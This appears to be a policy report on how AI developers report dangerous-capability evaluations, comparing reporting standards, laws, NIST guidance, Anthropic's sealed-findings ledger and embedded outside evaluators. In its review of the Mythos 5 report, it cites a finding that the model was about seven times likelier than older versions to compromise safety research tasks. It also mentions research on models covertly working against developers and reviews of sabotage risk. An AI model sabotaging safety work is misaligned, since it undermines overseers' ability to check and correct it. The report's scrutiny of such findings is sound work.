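The virology test also shows how an undescribed choice can mislead readers. In the version OpenAI used, the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested the same models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone relying on OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. OpenAI could have said that the easier format might not distinguish strong models, although it could not have warned readers that it was departing from SecureBio's recommended method, which was published only after the o3 report came out.

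Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours the model. Even so, a reader learns far more about danger from a comparison with experts than from one with earlier Gemini models.

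None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. No company printed a sample question from its benchmarks, fully described how it drew out the model's best performance, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and without a sample, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Reed and colleagues suggest printing one question with the dangerous details blacked out, as OpenAI did in 2024.

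These findings describe practice in early 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Their study is useful mainly as a baseline, like the survey of medical articles that Reid and colleagues did before STARD.

### A review of the Mythos 5 report

A year later, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's model report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Simula found similar practices at the other companies. It rated Anthropic better than OpenAI and Google at comparing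 its models with competitors' and at disclosing contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. An outsider who tests the public model and gets a lower score than the published one may not be able to tell whether the claim was exaggerated or the safeguard lowered the result. STREAM addresses this by having developers report which version they tested and which safeguards were active.

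Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic's report gave too little emphasis to a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and Anthropic put this result beneath what Simula describes as a reassuring headline. Simula repeats the ratio without the two underlying rates, which matter because a rise from 1% to 7% would be very different from a rise from 10% to 70%.

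A checklist would not detect this kind of problem, because the developer did report the result and a reviewer scoring the document would mark that item as met. In medicine, STARD for Abstracts addresses this by setting requirements for the summary, which is what most people read. STREAM has no separate requirements for summaries or launch posts.

### What the EU requires

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce any serious risks they find. Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission can fine a company that violates the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

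A footnote in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) summarises the three general requirements that the Code's safety and security chapter sets for evaluations. Results must be right for the conditions of the test (internal validity), hold in the real world (external validity), and be consistent when someone else repeats the test (reproducibility). These are high scientific standards, but the Code does not specify a number of attempts or a method for calculating uncertainty.

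The Code is more specific about the model report. Companies must describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how they drew out the model's abilities and, where applicable, how its scores compare with people's. They must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is stronger than STREAM's requirement of a single example, because a developer cannot choose random samples to make the test look good. However, companies send the full report to the Commission's AI Office and the public gets at most a summary, so a journalist or security manager who reads a launch post would gain little from the Code directly.

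In August 2025, METR published a template for companies writing their own safety policies. An earlier version followed a draft of the Code. The template has sections on rigorous evaluations, the testers' qualifications, and whether the testers had adequate resources. The last two affect how much weight to give a test that finds no dangerous capability.

### What US law and current bills require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not specify what a summary must contain. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons and found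 the risk low, without reporting any scores.

Another part of SB 53 may have more effect on the quality of claims. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that based "the model cannot do this" on ten failed attempts with poor tools would have some reason to worry about it. But a regulator could challenge the statement only if it found out about the ten attempts, which the law does not require the developer to publish.

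Developers can also use a dangerous model themselves before anyone outside the company knows about it. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the policy research organisation IAPS. IAPS says that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all require risk reports on such internal use, covering a company's safeguards and the remaining risks. The guide proposes a single format that would satisfy all three.

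No federal law requires developers to report their evaluations. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), has since been revised and would set no binding federal safety standards.
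- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

The SAFE AI Act might improve the statistics most, though it is not mainly about publication. An evaluator inside the company could ask for the failed runs and rejected findings that developers usually leave out. The effect on public claims would depend on how much the evaluator was allowed to publish.

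### Guidance from NIST and its partners

The most detailed official advice in the US is voluntary and comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, which are tests that software grades without a person. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three stages: defining the aim and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

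NIST's draft best practices recommend reporting confidence intervals or standard errors with each score, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. The draft also warns that giving a model more time to reason can inflate its score, and that internet access may let it look up the answers. It advises evaluators to consider publishing results for each question as well as the average, and not to claim more than the test supports. It describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

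The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 treats the number of trials per question as a balance between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that the same model often succeeded at a task in one run and failed at it in another. They also found that accuracy had risen steadily since early 2024, but reliability had improved only slightly.

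The Princeton group regards inconsistency as a weakness, and it is one for a company that wants to rely on an AI agent. But an attacker who can retry may find an inconsistent model more useful than one with the same average score that always fails the same tasks. This is another reason to publish results for each task.

In February, NIST published a companion document on statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Mythos Preview's perfect record on AISI's six longest tasks is a benchmark accuracy of 100%, but the model's generalized accuracy could be much lower. Evaluators often publish one score without saying which kind of accuracy it measures. NIST asks them to specify the kind and state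 the assumptions behind their calculations.

NIST also shows how to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but the average doesn't show that their results varied in different ways. On one set, the results were consistent on each question but much better on some questions than on others. On the other set, the questions were more alike in difficulty and the results on each were less consistent.

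In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the EU, published guidance that builds on the NIST draft. It advises evaluators to record every change they make while trying to improve a model's performance, why they made it, and how it affected the results. Without that record, readers can't tell whether a high score came from a good setup or from trying many setups and keeping the best. The guidance also recommends checking automated grades against human judgments on a representative sample. It deliberately leaves out trials with human participants, the interpretation of results, and agents that carry out long tasks with tools, although most of the disputed claims about Mythos concern work by agents.

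In August, NIST (2026) released draft guidance on designing evaluations. Canada's AI Safety Institute has proposed more general principles in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. These principles are meant to apply to all evaluators, not only those who run automated tests.

### Where the gaps are

The table compares these documents' reporting requirements and recommendations for developers with the five figures that matter most for claims about software flaws. "Gap" means no specific requirement or recommendation. The table also includes STARD-AI, the medical standard, for comparison.

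| Document | Precision | Recall | Computing cost | Number of attempts | Effort spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | gap | gap | token or time limits, not the total | number of runs, for full credit | number of graders and their method, not hours |
| EU Code of Practice | gap | gap | resources given to testers, no set figure | gap | gap |
| SB 53 | gap | gap | gap | gap | gap |
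| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | gap | gap | cost as part of the test design | trials per question | gap |
| International Network guidance | possible measure, depending on the purpose | possible measure, depending on the purpose | cost as part of the test design | trials as part of the test design | a human check on a sample, not hours |
| STARD-AI | yes, from the two-by-two table | yes, as sensitivity | gap | gap | who labelled the data, not hours |

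Only the medical standard requires the figures needed to calculate precision and recall. The International Network mentions both in an example about hiring software, where an employer might care more about missing good candidates or about interviewing bad ones. None of the documents calls for reporting the hours people spent checking results, which is the main burden that AI-found flaws place on curl's maintainers.

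The gaps in the guidance on precision and recall matter little for benchmarks, but they become a problem when a developer counts new flaws in real software. A company could follow all the AI guidance in the table and still announce thousands of vulnerabilities without saying how many had been checked.

The legally binding rules contain the least statistical detail. This is understandable, because a method written into a statute in 2025 could be out of date within a year. Lawmakers could instead require developers either to follow a named standard that experts update or to explain why they did not. SB 53 has no such requirement for evaluation results.

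### Burden and box-ticking

A common objection to reporting checklists is that only large companies can handle the paperwork. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work by asking mainly for information that anyone running a rigorous test would already have. They wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were often enough. They also provide a three-page template, which they think could save time for teams writing under pressure just before a release.

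Some requirements are expensive to meet. In STREAM's invented example of a human baseline, 15 experts work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, which comes to $24,000 before bonuses. A small developer can avoid this cost by showing that its model scores lower than a more capable one from another company. The exemption is sensible, but STREAM warns that if every developer compares its model only with the latest competitor, the accepted level of danger can gradually rise. The laws also limit the burden on small companies. SB 53's duty to publish risk assessments applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the safety chapter of the EU Code covers only models that pose systemic risk.

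A reporting standard can require everyone to state how many times they ran each task without setting a minimum that only large companies could afford. Running every task five times, as the Princeton researchers did, costs about five times as much as running it once, but reporting the number of runs costs nothing.

The second objection is that developers will fill in the boxes without telling readers anything useful. McCaslin and colleagues made avoiding this their first design goal, so they replaced vague questions with concrete ones. For example, they prefer to ask whether someone independently reviewed the answer key rather than how the developer built the test. The medical evidence supports this approach, because reporting improved most on concrete items.

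A report can score highly on STREAM even if its evidence is weak. A developer that never checked its automated grader against people, or that tested the model under only one set of conditions, can get full credit by briefly explaining why. These rules are fair to honest developers, and readers do learn that the check is missing. Reed and colleagues also found that some subjectivity in scoring was unavoidable even with detailed instructions, so a developer that marked its own report could score it generously.

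A checklist can also favour the kind of work its designers know best. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system that gathers published AI test results into a common format, acknowledges that it bases its idea of a complete evaluation on research dominated by English-language and frontier-scale work. A developer testing a small model in another language might have good reasons to leave many fields blank. It would help to allow "not applicable" with an explanation, as STREAM does for human baselines.

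The randomised trial at *PLOS ONE* suggests that reporting forms do become a box-ticking exercise when nobody compares the completed form with the document. Reed and colleagues made that comparison for three model reports with a team of three people, and gave the companies a chance to reply. They recommend doing the same for new releases. A similarly small team at a university or nonprofit could score every major model report soon after publication, and developers would know in advance that someone would look for missing figures.

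## Checking claims whose details must stay secret

A developer that announces its model has found thousands of unpatched software flaws can't publish the flaws, because attackers would use them before maintainers could fix them. A developer has even more reason to withhold a working protocol that a model produced in a test of weapons knowledge. But outsiders who never see the details have to trust the developer's account of them.

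### Totals and particulars

Totals, such as the number of rejected reports, runs or hours of checking, rarely help an attacker, who needs particulars such as which file contains the flaw and what input triggers it. Curl's maintainers published totals of their verdicts on Anthropic's November reports before they had dealt with all the bugs, and this gave attackers nothing to use.

A total can reveal sensitive details if it is narrow enough. If a developer reports "one unpatched critical flaw in this program," attackers learn where to point their own models. The developer can avoid this by reporting one total for several projects, or by waiting for the patch before giving a breakdown.

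Developers also keep secrets for commercial reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, while other information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The commercial reasons for secrecy remain after a patch removes the risk of helping malicious actors.

### How Anthropic seals a finding

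Since May 2026, Anthropic has published a ledger of hash commitments, which let it lock in the details of a finding now and reveal them later. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, whose fingerprints are usually written as 128 letters and digits. The same document always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its fingerprint or to construct a second document with the same fingerprint.

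Anthropic (2026) describes the procedure in the notes to its dashboard:

1. Anthropic writes a record of the finding, including the project, the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and any severity ratings so far. The record also contains a separate hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw.
2. It puts the record into a fixed format, with the fields in sorted order and no spaces between them, because one stray space would change the fingerprint.
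3. It publishes the fingerprint and a date on the ledger.
4. After sending the report to the maintainer, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
5. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the type of flaw, and normally publishes the full record.
6. A reader downloads the record, computes its SHA-3-512 hash and compares the result with the ledger.

The wait should soon get shorter. The disclosure deadline is now 90 days after the report. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens it to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. The company can grant extensions, and it generally withholds full technical details for another 30 days after a patch.

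A sealed record also has to be hard to guess. If Anthropic hashed only a project's name and a severity rating, an attacker could compute the fingerprints for all 2,720 combinations of the 680 projects and four ratings and see which matched. The long descriptions in the real records prevent this. A developer sealing something short, such as the test score that would count as dangerous, would need to add a long random number to it and reveal both together.

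### What a matching fingerprint proves

A match proves that the record existed when outsiders first saw the fingerprint, and that nobody has altered it since. Anthropic therefore can't wait for someone else to publish a flaw and then claim to have found it earlier. It also can't quietly change a severity rating in a sealed record. If a security firm revises its rating, the published page shows both versions.

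The dates on the ledger are weaker evidence. They come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. Garrity found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates in its first few months. If a fingerprint dated June first appeared in the August update, it proves only that the record existed by August. To prove the earlier date, Anthropic would have to deposit each fingerprint with an outside timestamping service when it created the record.

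A match also doesn't show that the flaw is real, since a false alarm can be sealed too. Readers still depend on the security firms, the maintainers or their own tests to find out whether it is.

It also does not show that the ledger is complete. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, while Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates. The company seals only findings that it has reported or plans to report, so most false alarms never get an entry, and nobody can calculate precision from the ledger. Some confirmed findings are probably missing too. If all 5,087 reported findings have entries, at most 2,262 entries are left for the 4,147 findings that firms had confirmed but Anthropic had not yet reported. At least 1,885 of those would have no entry, though they may include duplicates and other flaws that the company does not intend to report.

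Anthropic could close most of this gap by sealing every candidate before anyone reviews it, which would cost almost nothing. It could then number the fingerprints and use a future public lottery draw to choose the 400 that the firms review. Anthropic could not steer the sample towards easy cases, and outsiders would notice if any of the 400 verdicts never appeared. But they would still not know about a search that Anthropic left off the ledger. Medical registries have the same weakness when researchers don't register a study.

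### The ledger's corrections

Outsiders have found problems in the ledger. In June, Garrity noticed that it listed only 27 fixed findings, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. The ledger also lacked the FreeBSD flaw from the April announcement, and ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline with no details published. By November, Anthropic had added the FreeBSD flaw to its dashboard.

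Garrity's second check, around early September, found more mismatches. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The main ledger contained 82 CVE numbers, while the separate CVE list had 70. The counts for GitHub's security advisories were 77 and 49. Garrity suspected that an AI had written part of the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough.

Some of these differences may arise because Anthropic delays details until a disclosure window closes and omits advisories that the issuing body has not published. But readers can't tell whether a difference comes from these rules or from a mistake. Anthropic could publish a short table reconciling the totals without revealing anything about an unpatched flaw.

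On 2 November the company lowered its totals for all findings reported to maintainers, findings it had reported directly without a firm's review, and findings that maintainers had acknowledged. It had discovered that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, so it marked them in the ledger and stopped counting them, along with some findings it had withdrawn. The company did not say in its note how many there were.

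The acknowledged total fell, so maintainers had probably spent time answering some of the duplicate reports, which the corrected figures don't reflect. The total for reports reviewed by firms was not lowered. The firms may have caught duplicates before they reached maintainers, but new reports during October could also have offset a reduction.

Anthropic deserves credit for the correction. Outsiders could not have found the duplicates in the sealed records until the company revealed both descriptions of the same bug, because the two descriptions have unrelated fingerprints. In September, Garrity had counted only two entries marked as duplicates.

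### Three tiers of disclosure for biology

Sealing works for software because maintainers can fix a flaw and make its details much less dangerous. Nobody can patch a pathogen, so a developer might never be able to open a sealed record of a dangerous protocol. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, proposes sorting information by who may see it. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* has three tiers:

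| Who may see it | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question and scientific field; general method; participants' background; models tested\*; sample tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; results on public benchmarks; limitations |
| Trusted experts, other developers and government agencies | Full description of the threat\*; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results\*; how testers enhanced the model\* |
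| The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model\*; training data; private test questions |

An asterisk means the tier can change with the result. For example, the Forum would normally name the tested model, but not if the test showed that an unreleased model was easy to exploit.

Most of the statistics in a good report belong in the public tier. The Forum wants developers to publish accuracy, human baselines, limits on statistical power and one sample question from each benchmark, with any dangerous details removed.

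The Forum's decision to put elicitation in the second tier is harder to defend, because readers can't judge a claim that a capability is absent without knowing how hard the testers tried to elicit it. The Forum put it there because its experts did not agree on making it public, although many of them wanted to. It does suggest that developers could publish the hours they spent or general principles, such as whether the model had tools. Even the hours alone would help readers tell whether the testers spent an afternoon or a month.

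Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim a system lacks an ability, since describing a test the system failed is less likely to help anyone build a weapon. This is sensible, but if developers publish details only when the results are reassuring, an unusually brief report becomes a sign that the results were alarming. Developers can reduce this problem by deciding before the test which figures they will publish regardless of the results.

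### Outsiders who see the evidence

A developer can also show its secrets to a few outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. Anthropic did this with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR supplied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

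Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove non-public information. METR can disclose that Anthropic required this, and whether METR's findings depended on the information it removed.

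The access soon revealed a difference between the public and private wording. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The company also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Publishing the 1.97 figure would hardly help a competitor, but it would give readers a very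 different impression from "not yet".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its own estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR disclosed that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

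Those gaps matter because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. A count of confirmed flaws is less open to interpretation, so readers could place more trust in an evaluator's word about it.

Redaction was lighter in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In March, METR (2026) also read an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage risk and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. This kind of review can help readers who can't see what a company removed, because someone who has seen it judges whether the removal was justified.

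On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, and sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares the agreements with the clearest publication terms.

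| Evaluator | Access | What it can publish | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Its conclusions, and whether redactions affected them | Non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed areas, for six staff over four months | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
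| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests, for six weeks | Its report, and which requests for access OpenAI declined | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction on Apollo Research, which can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

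OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics think the company fell short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Transluce does not consider its own access employee-like.

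The ban on publishing results from internal-only models may be the most serious limit for claims about dangerous capabilities, because developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them even though the public won't.

The first assessments at OpenAI also concern alignment and safeguards. None would check a claim that a model had found thousands of vulnerabilities. Anthropic is working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which could help with claims about biology.

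### Who could hold up an announcement

A launch post on an AI company's website goes through none of the following checks used in medicine. Medical journal editors read a manuscript before the public does and can refuse to print it. A registry records that a study exists before anyone knows the result. A regulator such as the FDA can examine data that a company never publishes and keep its product off the market.

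Anthropic's ledger already serves as a partial registry, but the company hosts it and writes its rules. An outside body could host a better version, where developers would register a search before starting it and state its planned targets, number of runs and budget.

Embedded evaluators could do some of an editor's work. The developer would give them a draft of its announcement and the internal records behind each figure. They would then publish a short statement listing the figures that matched the records and those they could not check. Accountants do much the same for company accounts, without investors having to see the invoices. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around developers' claims and trying to verify or falsify each one, an approach that draws on auditing in other industries. Apollo is concerned with the risk of losing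 control of AI, and the number of confirmed flaws would be much easier to audit than claims about that risk.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that AI is ready for auditing, arguing that companies don't make structured claims that anyone can cleanly verify and that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but it applies much less to checking a count of findings, attempts or hours. A reporting standard would also supply the structured claims that Cotra finds missing.

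Independence is a harder problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff have social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR's November reports are some evidence against the first concern, since they contradicted Anthropic's public account on an important point, but they don't address the second. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't cancel its supervisors' legal powers.

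Companies currently hold the power to delay publication. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before they are published, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is reasonable for an unfixed weakness, but no assessor has a matching right to delay a company's announcement until the figures are right. Reporting in medical journals improved most reliably where somebody could delay publication until the figures were right.

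A law could give a government body that power. Such a body would also be the natural choice for biology, because the Frontier Model Forum already includes government agencies among those who may see the most sensitive material. Lawmakers could give that power to the evaluators proposed in the draft SAFE AI Act and let them publish totals.

Until then, large customers have some leverage. A bank or a software company can ask for the missing figures under a confidentiality agreement before it pays for access to a model. Before journalists repeat the headline number from a launch post, they can ask how many of the findings anyone has checked.

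Maintainers don't have to wait for access, because they receive the details of every flaw reported to them. Under OpenAI's plan for handling flaws found by AI, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Maintainers can also publish how many reports they accepted, as curl's did, but each project can check only its own share of a company's total.
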